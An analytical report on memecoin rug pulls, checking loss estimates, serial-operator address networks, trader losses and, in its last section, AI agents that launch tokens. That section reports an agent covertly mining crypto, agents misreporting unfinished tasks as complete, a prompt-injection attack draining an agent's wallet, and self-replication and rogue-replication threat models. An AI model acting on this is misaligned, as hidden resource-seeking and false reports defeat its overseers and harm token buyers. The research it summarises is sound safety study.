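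The paper's text puts the median below one hour for all three types, but this is wrong for freezing, according to its own figures. HODL FM reports that most of Chainalysis's suspect tokens lasted much longer, six or seven days. That figure measures the time until the operators abandoned the token, whereas Chen and colleagues measure the time until the first profit. An operator could take a first profit after half an hour and keep selling for days.

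### Checking the $151 million

Chen and colleagues traced at least $151 million from these tokens to 7,322 addresses. They followed the creators of the tokens and pools and added up those addresses' gains in SOL and the stablecoins USDC and USDT. This is a directly traced loss, but the published figures are inconsistent with each other.

| | Stablecoins | SOL |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses | 850 | 6,612 |
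| Mean per address | $10,805 | 59.96 SOL |
| Addresses × mean | $9.2 million | about 396,000 SOL |
| Published total | $17.8 million | $133.3 million |
| Largest single address | $10.6 million | 4,577 SOL |

Multiplying the number of stablecoin addresses by the mean amount received gives $9.2 million, about half the published total and less than the largest single address received. The published total for SOL implies a price of about $336 per SOL, above the record of just under $300 reached in January 2025. SOL was worth less than $200 for most of the five months after that record.

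Dividing the published stablecoin total by the mean gives almost exactly 1,645, so the researchers probably averaged 1,645 records instead of 850 addresses. If the SOL records outnumbered the addresses by the same ratio, the total would imply a SOL price of about $174, which is realistic for that period. The totals may therefore be right and the means mislabelled.

But if some of the extra records are duplicates, the totals are too high. The $10.6 million record cannot have been counted twice, because two copies would exceed the stablecoin total. If nearly everything else was counted about twice, the true total would be about $80 million. The $151 million figure is therefore uncertain, although the paper presents it as a firm minimum.

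The method also misses some of the money because it follows creators' addresses. In most of the labelled tokens, insiders did the selling, possibly from wallets that nobody could link to the creator.

The study probably also misses the largest cases. LIBRA launched in February 2025, within the study's period, on Meteora, one of the exchanges it covered. But people kept trading LIBRA after it crashed, so the activity filter probably removed it. A US judge froze $57.6 million in USDC in the LIBRA case, more than three times the study's entire stablecoin total. The $151 million therefore describes tokens whose trading died out, and averages about $2,000 per token.

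### Stars and chains of addresses

Far fewer people are behind these tokens than the token counts suggest. Crowdfund Insider reports that 445 individuals or groups launched 24% of the tokens Chainalysis found suspect for 2022, about five each, and that the most active launched 264. Solidus Labs describes one operator with over 9,000 scam tokens on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon blockchains. Chainalysis's numbers are lower partly because it counted only tokens that attracted real trading, which most mass-produced tokens never do.

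Operators who use a new address for each token are harder to count. Huynh, Cervenjak and colleagues (2024), in *Serial Scammers and Attack of the Clones*, looked for them by following money between addresses. They applied Cernera and colleagues' one-day test to a longer period, up to July 2024, and found about 161,000 rug pulls on Uniswap and 471,000 on PancakeSwap. Around 384,000 addresses had created the tokens or pools, or deposited or withdrawn the liquidity.

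A star is a group of at least five of these addresses that share a central address. The centre may pay for each address's first rug pull, collect at least 90% of the revenue from its last one, or do both. In 1,575 of the 1,709 stars on Uniswap, the centre only collected revenue. An investigator could have found these stars by following the proceeds, but not by looking for a common source of funds.

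The initial money often comes from a less revealing source, such as an exchange. One address received 5.5 ETH from the exchange OKX, put 5 ETH into a pool with a token called LIGHT, and withdrew 5.19 ETH within a day. The withdrawal from OKX does not link this address to any other on the public ledger.

In a chain, operators finish their rug pulls from one address, then send money to the next and start again there. The average chain had four addresses, but the longest had 274 on Uniswap and 713 on PancakeSwap. In one chain of 23 addresses, 74 ETH went from an address that Etherscan had labelled as a scam to an unlabelled one, which was used for another rug pull. Lists of known scam addresses are therefore of little use against operators who change address after each token.

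Some operators used more complicated flows, in which several addresses funded one rug pull and shared its proceeds. Stars, chains and these flows together accounted for 37% of the addresses on Uniswap and 44% on PancakeSwap.

### Clusters, and whether they are single operators

Huynh and colleagues also grouped addresses more loosely, putting two in the same cluster if they had ever exchanged ETH or BNB directly or had worked on the same rug pull. This produced 8,467 clusters on Uniswap, with 31% of the addresses there, and 18,042 on PancakeSwap, with 50%. The largest cluster contained 23,399 addresses.

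A rule like this can merge separate operators, because one payment between two of them joins all their addresses. The researchers therefore compared the tokens' code. Contracts were 73% to 74% similar on average within a cluster, and 21% to 27% similar across clusters. This is good evidence that most clusters belong to one operator or a team that shares code, but it is weaker for the largest cluster, because a few wrong links in a group of 23,399 addresses would hardly affect an average over thousands of clusters. The comparison also covered only clusters with at least two tokens that had public source code.

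Chen and colleagues found similar structures on Solana. In the stars they found, other addresses create tokens and pools, and all the proceeds go to one central address. In the clusters, several important addresses work together repeatedly and seem to divide the work, with some creating tokens, others supplying the first liquidity or pushing up the price, and others collecting the money.

The analysis covered only the 78 groups with more than 50 addresses and tokens combined. In 16 of these, a single address had launched all the tokens. The groups had a median of 36 addresses and were involved in a median of 48.5 tokens. All the addresses in a group may have belonged to one person.

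The median group made $5,052, or roughly $100 per token. The mean was $56,504 because a few groups made far more, up to $988,894. Together, the 78 groups were involved in about 6% of the labelled tokens but received only about 3% of the traced money, so launching the most tokens was evidently not the most profitable approach.

These profits are uncertain too. One group received 8,449 SOL, yet no group's total exceeded $988,894, so the researchers must have valued SOL at $117 or less. That was a realistic price for a few weeks in spring 2025, but their overall total implies a price about three times as high.

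*How To Cook The Fragmented Rug Pull?* (2025) flagged 105,434 pools that insiders appeared to have drained by selling from several wallets. The pool owner's wallet took part in only about a third of them. The paper identifies 127,252 wallets that sold this way in more than one pool and calls them serial scammers. Repeated selling does not prove that they are, since sniper bots also sell in many pools.

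### How wash trading inflates profits

Linking addresses also changes estimates of what operators earn. The creator of a Uniswap token called PUMPKIN put about 2 ETH into its pool, including two small purchases, and withdrew 9.27 ETH after 37 minutes. Counting only the creator's address, the profit was 7.25 ETH, or more than $11,000. But Huynh and colleagues found that two other wallets in the same cluster had spent 7.1 ETH on the token. After those purchases and fees, the cluster made only about 0.12 ETH, or less than $200.

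PUMPKIN is an extreme example of a common error. Ignoring purchases by other addresses in the cluster overstates the average profit per rug pull by 32% on Uniswap (2.69 ETH instead of 2.03) and by 24% on PancakeSwap (3.84 BNB instead of 3.11).

The corrected profits may still be too high, because Huynh and colleagues could subtract a wallet's purchases only if that wallet had also helped create or drain a pool. If an operator used a wallet solely for wash trading, its purchases were still counted as an outside buyer's. The same problem affects the $240 million that Cernera and colleagues estimated for earlier one-day rug pulls, and possibly the Solana total.

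### How typical "millions in days" is

Rug pulls typically take in their money within days, at least on Solana, but most take in less than the millions of dollars that stories about them often describe.

| Estimate | What it measures | Typical amount | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, 2022 | creators' profit per suspect token | about $3,000 (mean) | – |
| Chainalysis, 2023 | creators' profit per suspect token | $2,672 (mean) | – |
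| Huynh and colleagues, to July 2024 | profit per Uniswap rug pull in a cluster | 2.03 ETH (mean) | – |
| Solidus Labs, to 2025 | amount withdrawn from a Raydium pool | $2,832 (median) | $1.9 million |
| Chen and colleagues, first half of 2025 | stablecoins received per profitable address | $38 (median) | $10.6 million |
| Chen and colleagues, first half of 2025 | SOL received per profitable address | 6 SOL (median), about $1,000 | 4,577 SOL |
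| Chen and colleagues, first half of 2025 | profit per large group | $5,052 (median) | $988,894 |

The means in the table probably overstate the typical result, because a few large successes raise them. The medians from Chen and colleagues cover only addresses that made a profit. On BNB Smart Chain, most of the one-day rug pulls that Cernera and colleagues studied lost money.

Very few addresses on Solana could have received $1 million. One received $10.6 million in stablecoins. The other 849 addresses paid in stablecoins received about $7.2 million in total, so at most seven of them could have reached $1 million. Among addresses paid in SOL, the most any received was 4,577 SOL, worth less than $1.4 million even at the record price. None of the roughly 361,000 Raydium withdrawals that Solidus counted reached $2 million, even counting the depositors' own money.

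These samples miss some of the biggest cases, such as LIBRA, but adding a few dozen of them would hardly change the medians. The operators who made millions usually had publicity that most deployers lack. Presidents promoted TRUMP and LIBRA, while SQUID had the name of a hit television series and press coverage. AnubisDAO is harder to explain because it raised its money almost overnight without a website, but it launched in 2021, when buyers were pouring money into new DeFi projects.

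Repeating the scheme does not seem to be a reliable substitute for a large audience. None of the 78 large groups on Solana made $1 million, although some were involved in up to 219 tokens. At the median group's rate of about $100 per token, an operator would need around 10,000 tokens to make $1 million. Software could launch that many, but the operator would also need enough new buyers to keep earning $100 from each token.

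## What retail traders lose and whether new buyers keep coming, 2024–2026

Someone who makes $100 from each token needs a continuing supply of buyers who will lose that money. The supply depends on how buyers fare and whether they return or are replaced by new ones.

### How many wallets lose money

Loke's *Pump.fun Traders Are Making a Comeback*, an article for the price-tracking company CoinGecko, has the longest series on traders' results. It covers every wallet that traded on Pump.fun or PumpSwap each month from April 2024 to April 2026. Through the end of 2025, losing wallets outnumbered profitable ones in every month except May 2024. The worst month was June 2025, when 69.9% of wallets lost money. The pattern reversed in 2026, and in April only 26.7% lost money.

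Coinspeaker and Protos' *Over 50% of Pump Fun token traders lost money this month, report* both give other counts based on data from Dune, a site where analysts publish blockchain statistics.

| Source | Period | Wallets | Share that lost money | Median wallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinspeaker | six months to mid-2025 | 4.26 million | about 60% | lost up to $1,000 |
| Loke | June 2025 | 5.22 million | 69.9% | lost money |
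| Loke | March 2026 | 3.35 million | 30.0% | made money |
| Protos | March 2026 | about 1.37 million | 50.6% | lost a little |
| Loke | April 2026 | 3.14 million | 26.7% | made up to $500 |

Large gains were rare. In Coinspeaker's data, about 5,000 wallets, or one in 850, made more than $100,000, and 311 of them made more than $1 million. About 1,700 wallets lost more than $100,000.

The best figures on the top wallets' share of profits cover tokens linked to AI agents, not launchpad tokens in general. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) found 259,016 profitable wallets, of which the top 1% took 81.4% of all gains, or $1.81 billion. Those wallets averaged about $700,000 each, while the other winners averaged about $1,600. The median result was negative or close to zero on every platform. One wallet made $158 million, which would be impossible on a typical Pump.fun token, so profits there may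 be less concentrated.

### Why the figures disagree

Loke and Protos give very different results for March 2026. They counted different sets of wallets, since the numbers in Coinpedia's *Over 50% of Pump.fun Traders Lost Money This Month* imply a total of about 1.37 million, less than half of Loke's. Loke's method also misses many losses, as he acknowledges, because it counts only realised results. Someone who buys a token and still holds it when it becomes worthless has no recorded loss.

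He also adds up each wallet's purchases and sales across all tokens, so someone who bought a token for $100 in March and sold it for $40 in April could appear to have made $40 in April.

Loke's April figures suggest that the missing losses are large. Nearly seven wallets made more than $1,000 for every one that lost that much. Trading does not create money, so either a few wallets lost enormous sums or, as seems more likely, many losses went unrecorded. Loke attributes the ratio to unsuccessful traders leaving and more experienced ones remaining. That may be partly true, but experienced traders cannot all profit from one another.

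One person can also control many wallets, so counts of profitable wallets can be misleading. Suppose an operator buys $1,000 of a token with one wallet and sends the tokens to 20 others, which each sell their share for $40. The operator has lost $200, but the trade data show 20 profitable wallets and one losing wallet. Where Gafarov found one address funding several buyers of the same token, the median number of funded wallets was four, and 1% of cases had 44 or more. Loke did not filter out bots or wash trading.

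Coinspeaker's data include only wallets that had traded more than ten tokens, which leaves out anyone who tried a few and gave up.

In March, 96% of Pump.fun traders either lost money or made less than $500. Protos reports that a market analyst misinterpreted this figure and claimed that 96% had lost money.

Frequent trading is expensive even for someone who picks tokens as well as other traders do. Buying and then selling on Pump.fun's bonding curve costs about 2.5% in fees, so a trader who starts with $100, reinvests the full balance in 20 such round trips and breaks even on price each time ends up with about $60.

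Two counts show that most wallets lost money in 2025, and Loke's method understates losses, so this finding is fairly certain. The evidence that most wallets made money in 2026 is much weaker.

### The argument that buyers' money is limited

The bookkeeping for a single token, in which insiders can gain only what other traders lose, also applies to all memecoins together:

insiders' takings = other traders' net losses − fees − money left in the pools

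Winners can spend their gains on the next token, so the same $100 may pass through many tokens, shrinking with each fee. Only money from outside adds to the total. If the number of launches rises sevenfold while other traders' total losses stay the same, average takings per launch fall by at least six-sevenths after the extra fees.

One disputed claim is that the money runs out because losers leave and too few newcomers replace them. An analyst called Zimmerman made a related argument in a 2024 note for the research firm K33, saying that the number of coins could make Pump.fun "entirely unprofitable for traders", according to Blockworks' *Is the microcap memecoin moment over?* On the day Blockworks checked, users had launched 10,740 tokens and 136 had graduated.

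The number of wallets trading each month rose from 0.6 million in September 2024 to 5.3 million in May 2025, so buyers did not run out during that period. But Zimmerman's argument was about profits, and the share of wallets losing money also rose, from 58% to 63%.

### Wallets, trading and market value

The decline came in the second half of 2025. By November only 1.7 million wallets were trading on Pump.fun and PumpSwap. Over the whole year, the number of tokens listed on GeckoTerminal, CoinGecko's site for tokens traded on decentralized exchanges, rose from about 3 million to 20 million.

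| | January 2025 | Around the end of 2025 | Latest in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens on GeckoTerminal | about 3 million | about 20 million | – |
| Monthly Pump.fun and PumpSwap wallets | 3.9 million | 1.8 million (December) | 3.1 million (April) |
| Memecoins' market value, BestBrokers | $93.1 billion | $36.5 billion (January 2026) | – |
| Memecoins' market value, CoinGecko | – | $47.2 billion (November) | $24.1 billion (14 November) |

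The BestBrokers figures come from The Defiant's *Memecoin Market Cratered More Than 60% in 2025*, and the CoinGecko figures come from EconoTimes' *Dogecoin Hits Three-Year Low as Meme-Coin Market Cap Nearly Halves* (2026).

GeckoTerminal's count includes dead tokens, so buyers did not have seven times as many live tokens to choose from. A better comparison is between new tokens and active wallets in the same month. Marino and colleagues counted 655,770 launches on Pump.fun in September 2025, and Loke counted 2.48 million active wallets that month, fewer than four per new token. One wallet can buy many tokens, but most launches still competed for very few buyers.

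Market value is a poor measure of what new buyers spend, because older coins such as Dogecoin make up much of it and because it can fall along with the rest of the crypto market. The wider market does not fully explain the fall in memecoins' value, since their share of the value of all cryptocurrencies other than bitcoin fell from 11% in November 2024 to 2% two years later, according to CoinGape's *Altcoins Shed $408B as Memecoin Dominance Plunges From 11% to 2%*.

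BTC-ECHO's *Solana-Boom mit Haken* reports that Solana's users paid $816 million in transaction fees and tips in the first quarter of 2025, when TRUMP and MELANIA launched, and $89.5 million a year later. Traders pay tips to get ahead of others in the queue, so the drop suggests they were much less eager to trade, though these payments cover every use of Solana.

Daily trading on Pump.fun's own decentralized exchange still reached a record $2 billion in early 2026, BeInCrypto reported. Only about half as many wallets were active in January 2026 as in May 2025, so heavy traders or bots may have been responsible for the record volume.

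Pump.fun's daily revenue fell from $4.8 million to about $800,000 in the six months to June, according to The Block's *Pump.fun activity craters 80% in three months* (2026). The share of tokens that graduated had fallen by 80% in three months, to 0.26%. The Block linked the slump partly to traders switching to perpetual futures, which are bets on an asset's price that never expire. Those traders were still speculating and could return.

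Activity recovered again in the autumn. *Pump.fun (PUMP) Fell 25% in Two Weeks, Nearly 3 Times Solana's Drop* (Daodu, 2026) cites a company newsletter saying that the week ending 4 October had the highest revenue since September 2025. This is hard to reconcile with The Block's figure of $4.8 million a day for December 2025. At that rate, an ordinary week would have brought in nearly $34 million, far more than later revenue data suggest for October. The newsletter and The Block probably define revenue differently, and Pump.fun has said its fee dashboard has been inaccurate since it introduced new trading pairs.

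*What Auditing 832,941 Pump.fun Launches Taught Me About Memecoin "Success"* (Kamat, 2026) explains why a widely repeated graduation rate had to be withdrawn. Kamat's software watched most tokens closely for only a few minutes, so tokens recorded as failures could have graduated later.

### Whether takings per launch fell

No consistent data series shows how much insiders made per launch over these years. Pump.fun's bonding-curve revenue is a rough substitute because it rises and falls with trading.

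Pump.fun reached $100 million in revenue from 1.1 million tokens in 2024, or about $91 per launch, according to Crypto News Australia's *Pump.fun Hits $100 Million Revenue from 1 Million Memecoins*. Blockworks counted 1.83 million launches that year, probably at about the same time, which would lower the average to $55. Both averages include the old graduation fee of 6 SOL, which adds an average of roughly $11 to $14 per launch at $150 per SOL. Without the fee, the range is about $43 to $77.

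*Pump Crypto* (Frances, 2026) reports launchpad revenue of $45.4 million for the 30 days to 20 October 2026, or $1.5 million a day. Dividing the daily figure by the 54,500 launches a day that Gafarov recorded in late September gives about $28 per launch. Revenue per launch therefore seems to have fallen by between a third and two-thirds.

This is consistent with February 2026 figures from CoinMarketCap's *Meme Coin News*, which puts daily trading on Solana's launchpads at about $100 million and daily launches at over 30,000 tokens. At Pump.fun's current 0.95% rate, fees would be at most about $32 per launch.

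Total revenue still grew. The $100 million from the first eight months or so of 2024 averages about $0.4 million a day, roughly a quarter of the later figure. Buyers therefore brought in more money than in 2024, but the number of launches grew faster. An operator who launched the same number of tokens as before would probably have earned less, unless they were better than others at attracting buyers.

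### What brings buyers back

The number of buyers has repeatedly recovered, which is the strongest evidence against a fixed pool. It more than doubled between October and November 2024, the month Trump won the US presidential election, and doubled again between November 2025 and March 2026. The peak in May 2025 came three months after LIBRA collapsed, so that scandal did not keep people away for long.

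Rising crypto prices may also draw people in, partly because existing holders have more to spend. Bitcoin reached record highs in November 2024 and May 2025. But it set another record in October 2025, when the number of Pump.fun wallets was still falling, so high prices alone are not enough to draw people in.

Some of those wallets may have moved to competitors. Dune reported that several new launchpads had opened since April 2025, and that one of them, Moonshot's Create, accounted for over a third of new tokens on one day in June. By late 2026 trading had also spread beyond Solana. On 28 November, Solana had 44.6% of the $118 million traded on the main memecoin markets, BNB 23% and Robinhood 21.5%, according to EconoTimes' *Major Meme Markets Post $118 Million in Nov. 28 Volume, Up 15.5%* (2026). Counts based only on Pump.fun would miss buyers on these other launchpads and blockchains.

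A new platform can also take traders from an old one without attracting anyone new. In September 2026 the trading app Fomo earned more than Pump.fun's launchpad on 13 days. Frances reports that, according to a leaked contract from August, Pump.fun offered Fomo's traders $20,000 to switch and $30,000 a month afterwards if they deleted their Fomo accounts. The size of the offer suggests that active traders are hard to replace.

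### Why people return after losing

Research on pump groups found that gambling, overconfidence and a habit of repeating what worked last time help explain why people take part. Good surveys of launchpad traders are scarce, and the wallet counts do not show who returned, because someone who loses money and comes back with a new wallet is counted as a newcomer.

Small losses may partly explain why people keep buying. In April 2026, 94% of the losing wallets in Loke's data had lost less than $500. Many people could afford to lose that much and try again, as they might with lottery tickets.

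Publicity about winners probably also helps attract new buyers. On 20 October 2026 Pump.fun hired Kimchi, a pseudonymous trader who claimed to have made about $40 million on TRUMP. Its co-founder Alon Cohen said the next wave of users would come "from the masses". But Bubblemaps found that Kimchi had probably made only about $6 million (Lyon, 2026, *Pump Fun offers $2.5M prize as traders boycott its missing airdrop*). Two days after joining, Kimchi launched a token whose total quoted value peaked at about $15 million within an hour and had fallen to $170,000 by that night.

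The launch helped fuel a boycott of Pump.fun that spread over the next few days. The trader Jack Duval said he wanted to cut its revenue until it gave users the free tokens it had hinted at more than a year earlier, and that a few thousand traders would be enough. If he is right, Pump.fun relies largely on a small number of heavy traders, despite its millions of wallets. The boycotters also circulated a leaked chat in which Cohen wrote that users faced the "really really low odds that come with gambling". Many of them were evidently angry about how Pump.fun treated its traders, but Duval demanded a payout and did not ask anyone to give up memecoins for good.

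## Software agents that launch tokens, 2024–2026

An operator can profit from small takings when buyers are scarce if each attempt costs very little. Scripts have kept the cost of launching tokens low for years. Since 2024, people have also used AI agents, programs in which a large language model (the technology behind chatbots) uses tools such as a web browser or a crypto wallet to carry out a task. Reports of "AI-launched" tokens often omit how much of the work a person did.

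### How much the software decides

A script that deploys tokens in batches follows fixed rules. A person chooses the plan, sets the script running and collects the money.

An AI agent can interpret a request and choose its own steps. In *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) exclude fixed-rule trading bots from their definition of an autonomous financial agent. They rank agents by how closely people supervise them, from those that only give advice to those that manage money without anyone approving each transaction.

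Even at the highest level, people set the agent's goals. Safety researchers worry about an agent acting for itself, by seeking money nobody asked it to get or using the proceeds for purposes its owner did not choose. Investigators cannot identify this behavior from the blockchain alone, because a script, an agent that follows its owner's instructions and an agent that does not can all send identical transactions.

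### Truth Terminal and ElizaOS

Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on X, was the first AI agent to become famous for promoting a memecoin. Andy Ayrey, a researcher in New Zealand, created it in 2024, and the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. That October an anonymous person used Pump.fun to launch GOAT, a token based on one of the bot's running jokes. The bot promoted GOAT, whose market capitalisation reached hundreds of millions of dollars within weeks.

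Marino and Juels (2025) report in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that the GOAT in the bot's own wallet rose in value to over $1 million. This value was based on the quoted price, so selling the tokens would have brought in less. A stranger had created the token, and Ayrey has said that he reviewed the bot's posts before they appeared. The AI's contribution was promotion, which most deployers find the hardest part of a launch.

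ElizaOS, a free framework for building crypto agents, offers a "Token Launcher" agent that, according to its description, deploys memecoins, manages their liquidity, creates viral campaigns and builds communities. These are most of the steps in a pump-and-dump other than the selling, though an honest issuer would want them done too. The description is an advertisement and does not show how well the agent performs or how much its users have to correct it.

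Some "AI" projects may have involved less AI than buyers thought. Webull reports that a proposed class action alleges ElizaOS advertised funds as autonomous and AI-run although human insiders were involved. The allegation is unproven, but if it is true, the AI label, much like a celebrity's name, gave buyers a reason to buy a token that people controlled.

### Clanker, OpenClaw and Moltbook

Clanker began in late 2024 as a bot on the social network Farcaster. When a user posts a request for a token, the bot creates it on Base, a blockchain developed by Coinbase. The user chooses the token and decides to launch it, so the bot does little more than Pump.fun's website does.

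Clanker's busiest days came in early 2026, with 21,870 new tokens on 2 February alone, according to The Defiant's *Base AI Agent Ecosystem Surges as AI Social Platform Moltbook Goes Viral*. Interest in two new projects, OpenClaw and Moltbook, drove the surge. OpenClaw, first called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, is a program by the developer Peter Steinberger that runs an AI agent on the user's computer. Moltbook, which the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened in late January, is a discussion site for such agents.

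Some of the best-known tokens merely borrowed these names. MOLT reached a market capitalisation of $93 million, but The Defiant could not establish whether Moltbook was involved with the token. Protos reported in *Clawdbot creator Peter Steinberger* that a Solana coin using Clawdbot's name fell 96% in a day. Steinberger said he would never issue a coin and called any project that claimed his involvement a scam.

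The CLAWD token was named after an agent built by Austin Griffith of the Ethereum Foundation. Griffith said that neither he nor the agent had launched it. The person who launched it had assigned all the trading fees to the agent, so an investigator who followed the fees would have reached the agent instead of the token's creator.

Clawnch, a launchpad for bots, is closer to what the headlines described. By 3 February, bots had used it to launch more than 8,600 tokens and had earned over $1.3 million in trading fees, or about $150 per token. Base's *Clawnch Plugin*, an undated documentation page, gives a later count of about 140,000 tokens from Clawnch and related services. The page tells AI assistants to get the user's confirmation before launching or buying anything. Clawnch verifies some agents by having them sign a message with a secret key. The signature proves that the agent's key was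 used to approve the launch, but a person may have ordered it.

Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, collected 2.19 million posts from Moltbook's first two months and found that 62.8% of them, about 1.4 million, were token transactions. Most of these were short coded messages that claimed units of an existing token rather than launching a new one, using a system that outside developers had added to the site. The agents' owners had set them up to take part.

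*Form Without Function* (2026) explains that an OpenClaw agent with the Moltbook add-on downloads a list of instructions from the site every 30 minutes and follows it. Agents could therefore keep posting there whether or not they found it interesting. A person has to verify each agent by e-mail and with a post on X.

The number of agents on Moltbook overstates the number of people involved. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found one identical claim posted 2,411 times under 136 names, and suggests that a few operators ran many of the accounts. The Defiant cites a security firm that found a single bot had registered more than 500,000 accounts. A security flaw also let humans post as agents, and Ayan could not tell which accounts were autonomous. These problems make Moltbook weak evidence that agents choose to pursue money, though it is still good evidence that people will quickly set large numbers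 of agents to do so.

### No confirmed rug pull by an agent

There seems to be no confirmed case of an AI agent that decided by itself to launch a token and then took the buyers' money. The nearest candidate is Shellraiser, a Moltbook account. According to the vendor blog xpay, Shellraiser manipulated the site's reputation system to get about 300,000 upvotes and used the attention to launch a token, which fell 80% from its peak.

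That sequence resembles a pump-and-dump, but xpay relies on a post on X and does not show who sold the tokens or whether a person controlled the account. It also claims, without giving trading data, that thousands of agents bought at the same moment because they all checked Moltbook every four hours. *Form Without Function* gives the interval as 30 minutes.

Confirming such a case would take evidence from outside the blockchain, such as the agent's instructions, its activity logs and a list of everyone who could use its wallet. Investigators would need to treat a human operator's account with care, because the operator has a motive to blame the software. The lack of a confirmed case does not prove that none has happened.

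Marino and Juels cite researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba, who found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency (earn coins by doing computing work for a blockchain). Nobody had asked the agent to make money, and it did not cheat any token buyers.

Lobstar Wilde, an agent built by an OpenAI developer, had its own crypto wallet. On 22 February 2026 it tried to send someone a small tip but instead sent 52.43 million LOBSTAR tokens, worth $441,780 at the quoted price. *AI Trading Agent Accidentally Sends Entire $441,780 Memecoin Stack to X User* (Le, 2026) reports that the recipient sold them within about 15 minutes for roughly $50,000. CryptoRank puts the proceeds at about $40,000, says the agent had issued the token itself, and raises the possibility that the event was staged. By either estimate, the sale brought in about a tenth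 of the tokens' quoted value. The publicity then helped LOBSTAR's price nearly triple from its low.

### The N3ON impersonation

A person can also use AI for a single step of a memecoin fraud. David Anthony Sanchez, a Florida man, pretended to represent the streamer N3ON and told the organisers of a memecoin that N3ON would endorse it. He created accounts that looked like N3ON's, signed agreements in N3ON's name and sent them an AI-generated recording of N3ON's voice. The organisers transferred about $260,000 in crypto, according to WPTV's *Port St. Lucie man sentenced to nearly 4 years*.

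Sanchez pleaded guilty to money laundering and aggravated identity theft. A judge sentenced him to 47 months in prison and ordered him to repay the victims, as Engadget's *Man sentenced to 47 months in prison after using AI* also reports. The victims were the people launching the coin, not its buyers, though the same kind of recording could presumably mislead buyers too.

The AI in this case produced a voice. Sanchez did the negotiating, received the crypto and converted much of it into dollars.

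### Marino and Juels's argument

Marino and Juels argue that access to crypto gives AI agents new ways to cause harm that a bank account would not. A bank must identify its customers and can block or reverse payments. On a blockchain, an agent can hold money under an address with no name attached, and usually nobody can cancel its transactions or delete its smart contracts. Their concern covers agents that make mistakes, are misaligned or are controlled by criminals.

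They illustrate this with an agent whose owner tells it to increase its crypto holdings however it sees fit. The agent launches a pyramid scheme, a smart contract that pays early participants with later participants' money. Marino and Juels divide the resulting dangers into three categories:

- **Autonomy.** Nobody can easily stop the agent or undo what it has done. The contract may go on taking people's money even after someone has shut the agent down.
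- **Anonymity.** Investigators may be unable to trace the contract to the agent that wrote it, or even to tell that an agent was responsible. They also cannot count how many similar schemes agents are running.
- **Automaticity.** A smart contract can guarantee payment to a stranger who does a job, so an agent can recruit accomplices who have no reason to trust it and may not know it is software.

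Rug pulls differ from pyramid schemes in ways that affect how well these categories apply. Anonymity applies fully, since token deployers already depend on it. Autonomy applies only in part, because a rug pull does its harm within hours and an emptied pool attracts few new victims. It matters mainly because buyers cannot reverse their payments. Automaticity probably matters least, because a contract can verify a transfer but cannot easily verify that somebody promoted a coin well.

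Marino and Juels consider several objections to their argument. One is that blockchains are less lawless than they suggest, because exchanges identify customers, stablecoin issuers can freeze money and anyone can read the ledger. Another is that developers may learn to make agents reliably safe. A third is that the harms they describe are familiar crypto crimes, committed by agents instead of people. They answer that agents can operate on a larger scale than people, tend to make errors, and may seek money as a means to another goal.

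The third reply is fairly strong for rug pulls, because anonymous operators were already running long chains of addresses and launching thousands of tokens before agents could. Agents add a new difficulty, which is that an investigator who successfully traces a scheme might find nobody to arrest.

Marino and Juels propose testing models before release for a tendency to create fraudulent contracts, hide transactions or learn to use crypto without being taught. They also suggest spending limits, wallets that need a human's signature, contracts with an off switch, and systems that monitor the blockchain for signs of agent activity. Companies could require human approval for unusual transfers, though Marino and Juels warn that an agent might trick people into approving them.

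Spending limits and off switches help an owner control an agent, but they would not restrain one that had escaped its owner and could create a new wallet without those controls. Checks by exchanges and stablecoin issuers are more useful in that case because they do not need the agent's cooperation.

### Creation and attention

An agent adds almost nothing to the creation of tokens, because a simple script can already launch them cheaply all day.

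Language models could help these schemes most by attracting buyers. The comment bots that Luo and colleagues describe post slogans that would fit any coin, whereas a language model can write about a particular coin, answer questions and keep up several personalities at once. Such models can also be persuasive. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had people debate either another person or GPT-4, a 2023 model. When GPT-4 had basic personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive in 64% of the debates where the two sides weren't equally persuasive. However, the debates were about social and political questions, and nobody had to spend money.

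A persuasive message also needs an audience. Truth Terminal had one partly because a bot promoting a coin was a novelty and a famous investor had already given it money. Thousands of agents launched tokens in early 2026, and fees on Clawnch averaged about $150. If every operator can use the same models to write better promotions, much of the advantage will cancel out, because buyers have limited money and time.

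### Extraction and usable money

Language models are poorly suited to the fastest part of the scheme because sniper bots compete in the first two seconds after a token appears, and a model often needs longer than that to answer. An agent would have to leave those trades to the same scripts that everyone else uses. It could still choose when to sell over the following minutes or hours, but the small simulated return of Luo and colleagues' copy-trading system is weak evidence that this would be profitable.

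An agent working alone can also fail without noticing. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of how AI agents misbehave, found that they often reported unfinished tasks as complete. Some removed their own ability to act and still failed to achieve the goal. A human operator who checks the balance once a day would catch many such errors.

Agents that promote tokens are also vulnerable because talking to buyers requires them to read messages from strangers, some of which may contain hidden commands. Marino and Juels mention AIxbt, a popular crypto agent that sent an attacker about $100,000 worth of ETH after this kind of attack. These failures are not permanent, since agents have been getting better at long tasks quickly.

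The proceeds also have to be usable. A person who wants to exchange SOL for ordinary money may have to show identification, but an agent that needed only computing power might not need a bank account. Marino and Juels describe x402, a payment standard that lets websites charge agents in stablecoins, though an issuer can freeze the coins.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested some of the necessary skills in *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a set of tasks an AI would need to do to copy itself and survive. Given ten attempts, the best model succeeded more than half the time in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. Models could rent servers from cloud companies but struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies of themselves running. Those models are now well over a year old, so newer ones may do considerably better.

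*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, 2024), published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, describes AI agents outside human control that earn money, buy computing power with it and run more copies of themselves. METR found no decisive barrier to agents doing this on a large scale, provided they were capable enough. It estimated that 5% of the market for business e-mail fraud, in which criminals trick companies into sending payments, would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. By comparison, all the Solana rug pulls that Chen and colleagues labelled took an estimated $151 million in six months. A capable agent might therefore have better sources of money than memecoins.

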